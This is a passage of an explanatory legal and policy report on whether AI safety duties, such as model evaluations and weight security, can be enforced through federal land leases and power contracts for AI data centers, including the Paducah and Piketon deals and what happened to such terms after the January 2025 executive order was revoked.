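# Enforceability of safety obligations in federal land leases and power contracts for AI data centers

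## What are these leases and power contracts, and who signs them?

The United States government has unused land at military bases, nuclear laboratories and former uranium plants. Since 2025 it has offered some of this land to private companies as sites for AI data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The companies pay for the buildings and often for new power plants, while the government remains the landlord. Some people who work on AI policy want the government to provide the land or electricity only to companies that accept safety duties, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or guarding them against theft. They want these duties to apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train models at or near the most capable level of the time.

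Much of the appeal of putting safety obligations in leases and power contracts is that executive orders are easy to revoke. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it by signing another, as President Trump did with the January 2025 order that told agencies to put safety terms in data center leases. To change the terms of a lease, the government normally needs the other party's consent. How much protection that gives depends on what the contracts are and who signs them.

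### The contracts

A ground lease is a long lease of land on which the tenant builds and owns the buildings. The landlord, here a federal agency, is called the lessor, and the tenant is called the lessee. The Air Force has offered land under ground leases at five bases. According to its answers for bidders, *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, private companies would finance, build, own and run the data centers, and the proposed term at Edwards Air Force Base in California is 50 years.

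The military's version is the enhanced use lease, which covers base land that the military does not need for now but wants to keep. The tenant pays at least the lease's market value, in cash or in kind. The Air Force mentions support for base gyms and chapels as examples of payment in kind.

Federal leases already impose more duties on tenants than private ones do. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) describes recent Army examples that give the agency a right to inspect and require the developer to restore the land at the end of the term. Private ground leases usually require less. Inspection rights therefore have precedent, but the lease duties the paper describes concern the site and the environment. A limit on what a tenant's computers may be used to train would be a different kind of term.

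Two further contracts deal with electricity. In a power purchase agreement, a buyer makes a long-term commitment to buy electricity from a particular generator or seller, and a power company can often borrow against that commitment to build the plant. Under an electric service agreement, a utility supplies a large customer such as a data center. These contracts matter nearly as much as the land. In 2026 RAND, a research organization, compared 31 candidate sites and found that almost none of the federal ones had enough generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. It also found that at this scale the energy infrastructure costs about as much as building the data center.

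Any of these contracts becomes binding when each side has promised something of value to the other (land for rent, power for payment) and someone with authority to commit each side has agreed to it. For a lease of this kind, they agree by signing. A federal official can bind the United States only as far as the law allows. Once both sides have signed, neither can change the terms alone unless the contract or a statute reserves the right to do so. Before then, the parties may go through many formal steps while owing each other very little. For example, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that looks after the nuclear stockpile, chose a company to negotiate for land in South Carolina, it said the choice "does not constitute a final lease award" (NNSA, 2026).

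A lease also differs from a purchase contract. Doran and colleagues explain that when an agency is a data center's customer, federal procurement rules apply, and typical contracts include audit rights, incident reporting and security controls. An agency that only leases out the land is not buying computing, so it does not get those terms. The Air Force, for example, neither requires nor guarantees that it will use the data centers on its bases. An agency that wants a safety duty would have to write it into the lease.

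### The laws that allow the leasing

Each agency needs a statute that authorizes it to sign a lease. For the military departments, that statute is 10 U.S.C. 2667. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026), it generally limits a lease to five years and lets the military revoke it at will. The department's secretary can grant a longer term, give up the right to revoke at will, or both, after finding that this promotes the national defense or serves the public interest. The department must normally hold a competition for the lease, and it must also carry out an environmental review. For its current offer, the Army requires that review to be finished before it signs.

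DOE relies on older nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, together with the act that set up the department, lets it sell or lease real property that the government acquired for atomic energy purposes. The 1993 Hall Amendment also lets DOE lease unneeded property at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. The trade magazine POWER reported that DOE cited both authorities when it sought offers for the site of its closed uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

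The Bureau of Land Management, which manages most of the federal government's open land in the West, often grants rights of way instead of leases. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 allows it to give a company the right to put a power line, pipeline or generating plant on public land. A right of way permits a stated use and usually gives the holder less control of the ground than a lease. It could matter to a data center whose power has to cross public land, but the leasing programs described here belong to DOE and the military.

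### The chain of parties at Paducah

Paducah shows how many parties an arrangement of this kind can involve. The 3,556-acre site housed a uranium enrichment plant that stopped operating in 2013. DOE asked for offers in November 2025 and announced on July 29, 2026 that it had chosen a privately funded project of more than $100 billion, with a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus. By the utilities' rule of thumb, that much power would serve about 1.35 million homes.

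Brookfield, an investment firm, is to lease the land from the Department of Energy and develop and operate the campus. NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, is to build and own up to 2 gigawatts of gas generation and 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. Contractually, the electricity will pass from NextEra to Brookfield through two member-owned cooperatives. Big Rivers Electric Power Corporation will provide wholesale service and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative will provide retail service, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, has to approve the power service agreement.

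None of these companies trains frontier AI models. Whoever does so at Paducah will be a customer for space or computing capacity, and that customer had not been named as of July. According to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), a Brookfield spokesperson said that talks with commercial partners were continuing. The article also reports Brookfield's estimate that about 30 percent of the money would go to construction and power and the rest to equipment such as servers and chips. The customer could be a frontier developer, or it could just as well be a cloud company that rents the machines out, which would put the developer one step further from DOE.

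A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. If DOE wrote into the Paducah lease a duty to test every new model for dangerous abilities, Brookfield would owe that duty, but it has no frontier model to test. The lease could instead include a flow-down clause, which would oblige Brookfield to put the same duty into its contracts with subtenants and customers. A cloud company between Brookfield and the developer would then have to include the duty in its own contract with the developer. If any contract in the series left the clause out, the developer would owe nobody the duty, and DOE would have a claim against Brookfield for failing to secure it.

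Even with every clause in place, DOE could act directly only against its own tenant. It could penalize Brookfield, or as a last resort take back the land, for the actions of a company that has no contract with DOE. That risk might lead Brookfield to police its customers, but Brookfield would also want to keep a customer that pays the rent. DOE could partly solve this problem by requiring the developer to sign a separate agreement with the government before moving in. This is easiest to demand before DOE grants the lease, while it can still refuse to.

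The Army and DOE have chosen similar firms elsewhere: an engineering contractor, another investment firm, and a data center operator. At Piketon, Ohio, where DOE is reusing its Portsmouth uranium plant, the lessee is SB Energy, a developer of power and data centers that belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. At this site, however, the frontier developer is named. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to secure about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity on the campus, "working with SB Energy, NVIDIA, and the U.S. Department of Energy." The legal relationship is narrower than that wording might suggest. Exchange Monitor's *Nvidia reaches agreement for DOE Portsmouth data site* quotes SB Energy as saying that it will build, own and run the data center, and that OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. OpenAI is therefore a tenant of SB Energy, which is itself a tenant of the government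 on the federal part of the site.

Nvidia, which makes the chips, is also giving credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant takes its place (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A federal landlord that acted against SB Energy over OpenAI's conduct could therefore cost Nvidia money too.

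Local officials have tried to address the same gap by defining the company broadly. In a term sheet dated November 18, 2026, which sets out payments and other terms for the Piketon campus, Pike County (2026) uses "the Company" to cover SB Energy and its affiliates, together with the project's owners, tenants, operators and successors. As worded, this includes OpenAI, which the term sheet names as the tenant. But a definition in a contract between the county and SB Energy cannot by itself bind a tenant that has not signed, so OpenAI would still have to accept the duties in its own lease or in a separate document. The county was also still asking for public comments before reaching a final agreement.

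### Where federal leasing stands in late 2026

Whether an agency has signed a lease or only begun talks makes a large difference to anyone who wants to add a safety term. Talks are still under way for most of the projects.

| Site | Landlord | Private party | Stage at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piketon, Ohio | DOE | SB Energy, with OpenAI as its tenant | Lease signed for about 189 acres; DOE was still working on leases in August |
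| Paducah, Kentucky | DOE | Brookfield | Developer chosen in July; no signed lease announced, it appears |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | DOE (NNSA) | Amentum | Negotiations since July |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | DOE | None | DOE turned down the proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | DOE | None named, it appears | DOE has asked for proposals |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | Exclusive negotiations since March |
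| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | Exclusive negotiations since March |
| Five Air Force bases | Air Force | None named, it appears | Offer opened in October 2025 |
| Nine Army bases | Army | None yet | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Piketon is the furthest along. The Department of Energy (DOE), SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio presented the project in March 2026 as a 10-gigawatt data center with up to 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). The best evidence that a lease has been signed is DOE's *CX-270956* (2026), an environmental notice of April 29, which records that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC "has leased" about 189 acres there for AI and cloud data centers. A separate DOE bulletin named SB Energy as the company leasing the federal land, so the LLC is presumably SB Energy's vehicle for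 the project.

Yet *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, an article by Pounds for a small regional outlet, reports that in late August a DOE spokesman still described the department's task as completing and signing leases at Piketon and Paducah. The two accounts are compatible. The April notice labels the 189 acres "Batch 1", which implies that DOE is leasing the land in pieces, and Pike County's term sheet puts the whole campus at several thousand acres. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) describes the campus as a mixture of private land and cleaned-up DOE land. If the government took its land back, it would get only the buildings on the federal parcels.

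The Paducah partners said in July that the deal was "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation", and the August remark suggests the lease was still not final a month later. Savannah River is at an earlier stage. On July 20, NNSA picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation, which would start with natural gas and later move to nuclear.

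DOE asked for proposals on two parcels at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and received some by the December deadline, but Pounds reported that DOE was turning them down for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. It has not ruled the site out. Idaho National Laboratory was among the first four places where DOE planned to invite data centers, but DOE does not seem to have chosen a developer there. Idaho is also talking with DOE about a campus for the nuclear fuel industry that might include data centers. Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reported on December 2 that those talks continued and that no state had a final agreement.

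The Army's first two projects are similarly unfinished. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026), published on March 26, named Carlyle, an investment firm, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds of KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army then had to negotiate the lease and other terms exclusively with the selected companies. It hoped to have the first computing capacity running at Fort Bliss in the 2027 fiscal year, which leaves little time, but it does not appear to have announced a signed lease for either site. The Air Force does not appear to have announced one for any of its five bases either: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia.

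In its newest offer, on November 19, 2026, the Army invited proposals for nine more bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists them as Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Fort Bragg, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Blue Grass Army Depot, Tooele Army Depot and Sierra Army Depot. The initial term is 25 years. This time the Army mainly wants power plants, preferably with a data center attached. It will accept a power plant without a data center but will not consider a data center alone.

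The change of emphasis is some evidence of how much bargaining power the government has. The National Law Review described the results of the 2025 offers as mixed, because developers were wary of federal restrictions when they could find comparable private sites. Every added duty, including a safety duty, makes federal sites less attractive by comparison. The government's position may have improved since then, because local opposition to data centers has grown (Cook cites an August poll in which about three in five adults opposed new ones in their area) and a fenced military base can be less exposed to local land-use rules.

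The Army also sets conditions that go well beyond the state of the land. Its November offer limits bidders to American companies under majority domestic ownership and control, and restricts foreign participation and equipment sourcing. Bidders must accept these security terms to get the site. But the terms apply to the company that bids, and the offer leaves that company to find its own customers for the computing capacity. The Army could therefore sign a 25-year lease before anyone knows which developer, if any, will train models there.

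## What happened to the safety terms ordered in January 2025?

Federal agencies do not appear to have signed any leases containing the safety terms. President Biden ordered the terms on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, apparently before DOE or the Defense Department had opened a competition for the land. Since then, the agencies have asked developers for more ordinary duties, such as protecting the site, keeping out foreign owners and restoring the land afterward. The general lease requirements DOE published for Oak Ridge, for example, do not oblige anyone to test an AI model or act on the result.

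### The four safety terms

Biden's Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed DOE and the Defense Department to find at least three sites each, if possible, and lease them for data centers capable of developing models at or near the state of the art. Section 4(h) listed ten kinds of lease term. Most dealt with matters such as construction dates, clean power, costs and American-made chips, but four concerned the security of the site or the risks of the models.

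Term (iv) required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards had to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The Commerce Department was to choose the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models.

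Term (v) required the owner or operator of a data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models at the site, in order to assess national-security and other significant risks. A memorandum of understanding often records what the parties intend to do without creating duties that a court would enforce. A lessee that refused to sign one would have broken its lease, but acting against a lessee that signed and then cooperated slowly would have been harder, because the order did not specify which tests to run, when to run them or how much access the testers should get.

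Term (vi) required companies to report who was financing the data center and the models operating in it. They also had to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or Energy considered a national-security concern. This duty was more definite than the one on evaluation because a secretary could tell the lessee which investor to keep out.

Term (vii) called for "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. It also required companies, where appropriate and consistent with procurement law, to offer the government access to those models on terms at least as good as the market's. The White House explained in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the evaluations would look for both risks and ways the models could advance national-security objectives,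 so a model's skill at hacking could have counted both as a risk and as a reason for the government to buy access.

The evaluation term also had a gap that would matter at the sites now under development. It applied to private companies "owning or operating" a data center, and the order defined the private parties as companies with a DOE or Defense Department contract. At Piketon, such a term would have required SB Energy to sign the memorandum but not its tenant, OpenAI, even though the memorandum had to cover any model developed or run at the site.

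The departments had to require each of the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defense, national security or the public interest, "as appropriate." The limit to existing authorities is routine, because a president cannot use an executive order to give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. The public-interest condition gave the departments more discretion. A secretary who thought model evaluations would deter bidders could have decided that they did not serve the public interest and left them out without defying the order. Term (vii) repeated "as appropriate" for the recurring assessments, which made them even easier to omit.

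Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware on military sites, with "appropriate penalties consistent with applicable authorities." DOE had to impose much the same rules on its own sites as far as the law allowed. (The section links these rules to "subsection 4(g)(iv)," a criterion for choosing bidders, but the drafters presumably meant 4(h)(iv), the security standards.) These regulations might have penalized a lessee for failing to protect its chips, but not for its model's poor results in an evaluation.

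Section 4(h) did not oblige a lessee to stop training a model, delay its release or add safeguards, even if the AI Safety Institute tested the model at one of these sites and found that it could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The lessee only had to sign the memorandum and take part in the assessments. If it did both, it would not have been in breach, and DOE could not have used an ordinary clause allowing termination for default. The order itself set no lease remedy for a failed evaluation. The departments could have written a stronger duty into the leases, however, because the order described what the terms had to accomplish and left the wording to them.

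### Missed deadlines and revocation

The order gave the two departments until March 31, 2025 to invite proposals, and each competition had to close within 30 days. Bidders would have had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and the security measures they proposed. The departments had until June 30 to announce winners and develop the framework for the leases. The targets were to start construction by January 1, 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027.

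The Department of Energy (DOE) kept roughly the same construction targets but did not invite proposals in time. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), due for publication on April 7, listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they would want from a lease. The document stated that it "does not constitute a solicitation." DOE tied it to an AI order that Trump had signed on January 23, although Biden's order was still in force.

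The request discussed possible lease terms. One would make companies bear all the costs and liabilities of building and running the data centers, including grid upgrades, and closely resembles a cost term in Biden's list. The discussion did not mention model weights or evaluations, so the safety terms were already missing from DOE's published plans more than three months before Trump revoked the order.

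President Trump revoked the January 2025 order in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order directs DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites for data centers and related infrastructure, and the Secretary of Defense to competitively lease suitable land on military bases. It contains no terms on model safety and does not address leases that agencies had already signed.

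Probably no lease was signed under Biden's order. The order required a competition before any lease, and neither the Department of Energy nor the Department of Defense seems to have held one before the order was revoked on July 23. Biden's own officials had only six days to act, and the first deadline, for identifying sites, fell more than a month after they left. The Department of Energy announced its first four sites on July 24, according to its slides. *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes the September 8 invitation for Idaho National Laboratory as "the first solicitation released under President Trump" to promote AI leadership using federal land. The Air Force opened its offer for five bases in October. The conclusion that no lease was signed is inferred from these dates, not stated by either department, but they leave very little room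 for an exception.

The episode therefore shows how easily a president's instruction can fail before anyone signs, but not whether a signed safety term would have survived the revocation. Executive Order 14318 states that it does not impair any agency's legal authority. If DOE's leasing statutes allowed it to ask for an evaluation memorandum in January 2025, they still do, although DOE is no longer instructed to ask for one.

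### What the agencies have asked for since

DOE opened four competitions between September and early November 2025, for its Idaho, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah sites, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. DOE's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, details what the department wanted from a lessee. Some of its requirements resemble the terms in Biden's order.

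| Term in the January 2025 order | Nearest general lease or project-plan requirement at Oak Ridge |
|---|---|
| Security standards, including for model weights | A plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks, with no mention of model weights |
| Memorandum on evaluating models | None |
| Reports on investors and limits on their involvement | Majority American ownership and control, with reviews for foreign influence throughout the lease |
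| Recurring assessments of models | Continuing security reviews of the project |

On security and foreign influence, DOE went further than Biden's order in one respect by naming a remedy. DOE may terminate the lease if it finds a significant risk that nobody can sufficiently reduce. The lessee cannot appeal DOE's decision on foreign influence, and it must report changes in ownership or control within 15 business days of learning of them. As worded, termination on these grounds does not require a breach, so a lessee could follow its security plan exactly and still lose the land because a new risk had appeared. However, DOE would have this power only if the signed lease included it, because the solicitation leaves the conditions for termination to the lease.

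DOE might argue that the security plan applies to a model capable of attacking power grids, because the plan covers "other security risks associated with the Project." The lessee would reply that the plan exists to protect the site and its contents, since DOE intended to tailor it to the "security needs of the site." The same dispute could arise over a ban on activities that harm "the adequate protection of the health and safety" of the community. The ban appears in a list of uses that DOE prohibits as incompatible with the site's security and operations, which suggests that it was meant for industrial hazards. Neither provision seems a safe basis for taking back a data center over a model's behavior.

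The selection criteria give some idea of DOE's priorities. The return to the government and the bidder's finances have the most weight, while the project plan, which includes the security plan, is one of the two factors with the least. DOE does ask about AI workloads in the project plan, but bidders must explain how they would process as many as possible with the available power and cooling.

DOE has more discretion over subleases. The lessee needs DOE's written approval for any sublease, and DOE may withhold it "for any justifiable reason." DOE also asked bidders to describe who would use the data center. If a frontier developer wanted to sublease the building from the lessee, DOE could refuse unless the developer accepted safety duties, though the two sides might dispute whether that was a justifiable reason. A developer that only bought computing capacity from the lessee might not need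 a sublease, so DOE would have nothing to approve.

The requirements for the land are much firmer. At the end of the lease, the lessee must restore the site to its earlier condition and remove any buildings DOE does not want. DOE can keep the others without paying for them. It expects monitoring of the restoration to last more than five years in most cases. DOE also requires a decommissioning bond to fund the work if the lessee fails to do it. The general requirements contain no comparable financial guarantee for any AI duty.

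DOE may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. Officials could use this right to inspect a fence or a generator, but it would not obviously entitle them to query a model or read the records of a training run, as an evaluator would need to. The project plan must also cover backup power and show how the data center would keep running without interruption, but this requirement does not govern what the computers do.

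The other DOE offers seem broadly similar. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that companies at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River have to build, operate and decommission the projects, and that the agencies judge proposals on technical readiness, finances and permitting plans. The National Nuclear Security Administration lists decommissioning and site restoration among the purposes of the Savannah River lease. For Paducah, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) cites three of Trump's orders as the policy behind the offer, including the one that revoked Biden's order.

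DOE planned to negotiate rights and responsibilities at the Idaho site with the companies it selected, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. DOE could still add a safety duty at that stage, but the company would already have prepared its bid and financing without one. DOE would also have little to bargain with besides the land, because it offered no electricity from its own network, no water rights and no fiber connection there.

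The Air Force's public notice for its five bases deals mostly with money and electricity and contains no duty about the safety of models, though the full request attached to it could go further. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) calls for projects that need more than 100 megawatts and cost at least $500 million. Developers would pay cash for the land and, if they build a power plant on the base, give the Air Force the right of first refusal on the electricity. Bidders must also explain how they would limit the effects of their energy and water use and plan for contingencies, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

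In April 2026 the Air Force offered about 4,700 more acres at three bases in Alaska (Department of the Air Force, *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*, 2026). A procurement website's summary of the request lists the project description, financial return, organizational capability and project plan as the selection factors.

The Army limits foreign ownership and equipment, and its recent leasing examples include inspection and restoration duties. These terms address who controls a project and what happens to the site. None of the Army terms reported so far concerns the safety of the models a tenant might train.

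The signed leases could contain safety terms that the solicitations lack. DOE attached a draft ground lease and a list of "possible mandatory clauses" to its Oak Ridge request, but the parties to a final lease can change a draft. DOE is known to have signed only one data center lease under the current program, at Piketon, and its text does not appear to be public. Piketon was not among the four sites that DOE announced in July 2025, so the four solicitations do not show what SB Energy agreed to there. No signed lease for the Army or Air Force projects appears to be available yet. An unpublished document could contain a safety duty, but outsiders could not check whether the lessee was meeting it.

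### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has since taken a different approach to safety commitments. On September 29, 2026, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

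One advantage of the accord over the leases is that several of the companies that train frontier models signed it themselves, so the government does not have to reach them through a landlord and a chain of subtenants. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding," NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If a signatory dismissed its auditor, the government could criticize it publicly or treat it less favorably in other dealings, but could not sue for breach. A lease would give the government a legal claim, but only if it contained the duty and the right company had agreed to it.

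## Does a contract term outlast the executive order behind it?

A company that signed a lease or contract containing a duty still legally owes that duty after a president revokes the order that led the agency to ask for it. But the company owes it to the government, which can choose not to enforce the duty or agree to delete it. Three recent revocations involved orders behind contract clauses on equal opportunity, minimum wages and COVID-19 vaccination. In each case, revoking the order did not by itself remove the clause from signed contracts, but no federal agency appears to have enforced the clause afterward.

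### What revocation changes

An executive order of this kind affects a private company in two steps. The president tells agencies to include a term in their contracts, and an agency then signs a contract with that term with the company. From then on, the agency has a duty to the president to keep using the term, and the company has a duty to the agency to comply with it.

Revoking the executive order ends the agency's duty under it and any authority it delegated to an agency head. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that a president can take back such authority at any time under 3 U.S.C. 301. But the company's promise is in the contract, so it lasts until the contract expires, both sides amend it, or one side ends it under a provision that allows this. In *Penn Bridge Co. v. United States*, a federal court called rights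 fixed in a properly authorized contract "inviolate."

Suppose DOE had signed a data center lease in the spring of 2025 that included the evaluation term from Biden's order. After Trump revoked the order in July, DOE would no longer have had to put the term in its next lease, but the existing lessee would still have had to sign the evaluation memorandum.

The wording of a term can make it less likely to outlast the executive order behind it. A duty that applies only while a named order is in force ends with that order. A term may also depend on an enforcer whose powers come from the order, or on guidance that officials can withdraw. The equal-opportunity and vaccination clauses had these weaknesses.

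Because both sides must agree to an amendment, a president has limited power to add a duty to a signed contract. In March 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which requires contractors to promise not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting and similar decisions. Agencies had to start using the new clause on April 24 and to modify existing contracts by July 24, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Incorporates New Addressing DEI Discrimination Executive Order Provisions* (2026). GovDocs reports that officials had to make every effort to get existing contractors to agree. If a contractor refused, they could consider termination for convenience, which lets the government end a purchase contract without any breach. Agencies therefore had to ask for the new duty, although they could threaten to end the contract.

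The government can delete a duty from a contract much more easily than it can add one, because either change needs the company's consent and the company usually wants fewer duties. If the Piketon lease required SB Energy to have its tenant's models tested, and a later administration offered to remove that requirement, SB Energy would have little reason to refuse.

### Waiver and non-enforcement

An agency that dislikes a clause can ignore breaches of it instead of amending the contract. Officials have enforcement discretion, meaning they can decide which breaches to pursue, and courts are generally reluctant to make those decisions for them. Some discretion is unavoidable, since no agency has the staff to act on every late report. But DOE could use the same discretion to stop asking a lessee for evaluation results altogether.

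Declining to enforce a clause is easier to reverse than deleting it. If the clause stays in the lease, the next administration can start enforcing it again, although the lessee might argue that the government waived it by not enforcing it for years. Once both sides have deleted the clause, the next administration would need the lessee's consent to restore it.

Federal officials have limited power to give up the government's contractual rights. Unless a statute allows it, they may not waive rights that have already accrued to the United States, or change a contract to the government's detriment, without getting adequate consideration (something given in exchange for a promise) or some other benefit in return. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, explained this rule in a legal opinion (GAO 1997). It reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress, not individual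 officials, the power to dispose of federal property, including the government's contractual rights. In another decision, GAO likewise said that the government may not waive its right to strict performance without getting something in return.

The 1997 opinion arose from a real-estate deal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, had sold the old Custom House in Boston to the city in 1987 in return for a 10-year promissory note. The city defaulted in 1991. It owed more than $13 million at the time but discharged the debt in 1996 for about $6.1 million. GSA relied on a statute that let it "enforce, adjust, and settle" the government's rights from sales and leases of surplus property. GAO concluded that this statute allowed GSA to give a debtor more time but not to accept less money without getting something in return. (It was answering a general question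 about the statute and did not rule on the Boston sale.)

This rule would best protect a safety duty if breaching the duty meant owing the government money. If a lease charged the lessee $1 million for every week that an evaluation was late, and the evaluation was ten weeks late, the government would have accrued a right to $10 million, which an official could not simply forgive. But the law in force in 1997 let agency heads settle debts of up to $100,000 for less than the full amount, and larger ones with the approval of the Justice Department, which answers to the same president as the agency.

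A duty to carry out next year's evaluation has no obvious dollar value, so if the lessee offered slightly higher rent or faster construction in exchange for deleting it, it would be hard to prove that the government had received too little. Officials might also argue that the deletion alone benefits the government. When the Department of Labor rescinded its equal-opportunity regulations, it predicted more efficient contracting and lower compliance costs. DOE could similarly claim that a lease without evaluations would attract more investment.

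It is also unclear who would stop an agency that broke the rule. GAO issued its opinion almost two years after Boston had discharged its debt. By then Congress had taken away GAO's authority to settle government claims and given it to the White House budget office, which had sided with GSA. GAO could only suggest that GSA ask the Attorney General for a decision.

An earlier case, *S&E Contractors v. United States*, suggests that GAO would have little power to protect a safety clause. The Atomic Energy Commission had decided certain claims in a contractor's favor but then refused to act against the views of the head of GAO, so the contractor sued for $1.95 million. A commissioner of the Court of Claims found that GAO had no authority to review the decision, and the Supreme Court eventually ruled for the contractor. The case does not abolish the rule on waivers, because it concerned an agency's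 decision on disputed claims, which is different from giving up a clear right for nothing.

Private citizens would also have trouble suing. They would need standing in federal court, which generally means having suffered a particular harm that the court can remedy. Someone who feared that an untested model might help terrorists would struggle to show that DOE's deletion of a testing clause had harmed them in particular. The lessee would have standing but no reason to sue, so a court might never apply the rule unless the lease or a statute gave rights to somebody else.

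The rule still gives a cautious contracting officer a reason to refuse an improper waiver, and an inspector general something to investigate (GSA's inspector general requested the 1997 opinion). It could also help a later administration enforce the duty even if its predecessor had waived it for nothing in return. Officials can bind the United States only within their authority, so the new administration could argue that the waiver was never valid. This argument seems more useful for recovering an unpaid penalty than for enforcing a test that should have taken place years earlier, before the company released the model.

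### The equal-opportunity clause

President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contracts to include an equal-opportunity clause that barred employment discrimination and required affirmative action. Under the Department of Labor's regulations, most contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan for each establishment and set goals where they employed fewer women or minorities than expected. The Secretary of Labor could publish the names of companies that broke the rules, cancel or suspend their contracts, or bar them from future ones.

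These were serious remedies, and the department had decades of experience with them, but enforcement stopped within days of Trump revoking the order on January 21, 2025. George Mason University's list of agency memos includes one dated January 22 on the intent to suspend enforcement of contractual diversity terms. On January 24, the Department of Labor (2025) told all its employees to end investigations and enforcement under the order because it no longer had authority to carry them out.

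When the Labor Department stopped enforcing Executive Order 11246, the halt also covered agreements that companies had signed to settle individual cases. Proskauer's *DOL Ceases All Contractor Enforcement Activity Under EO 11246* quotes the instruction as including "all pending cases, conciliation agreements, investigations, complaints." In a conciliation agreement, a contractor typically promises to correct violations that the department has found. Although these duties were written for a specific company and signed by it, they had no more practical protection than a standard contract clause.

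Part of the reason was that other agencies signed most of the contracts, while the Department of Labor enforced the clause using powers the order had given it. As a landlord, DOE would instead get its power to enforce a lease from the lease itself and its leasing statutes. It could choose not to use that power, but it could not claim that revocation had taken it away. The same problem would have returned, though, if the lease had let Commerce's AI Safety Institute decide whether a lessee was complying and the institute had that role only because of Biden's order.

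Amending the contracts took longer than stopping enforcement. Clark (2025), in *CAAC Letter 2025-01 Supplement 1*, told civilian agencies on February 18 how to drop nine provisions and clauses from new contracts, but let each agency decide what to do about existing ones. The agencies chose different methods:

- The Department of Defense's *Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity in Federal Contracts* (2025), issued on March 4, ordered officials to take no enforcement action and to remove the clauses from existing contracts. They could skip contracts with less than six months left and no option to extend.
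- The Department of Agriculture planned to update each contract at its next modification or when it next exercised an option, according to Baker (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation Regarding Executive Orders 14173 and 14168*.
- GSA told its officials to modify newer contracts. For those with less than six months left, they only had to notify contractors that GSA would no longer enforce the clauses, as NT Lakis' *GSA Directs Removal of EO 11246 Provisions from Federal Contracts and Solicitations* reports.

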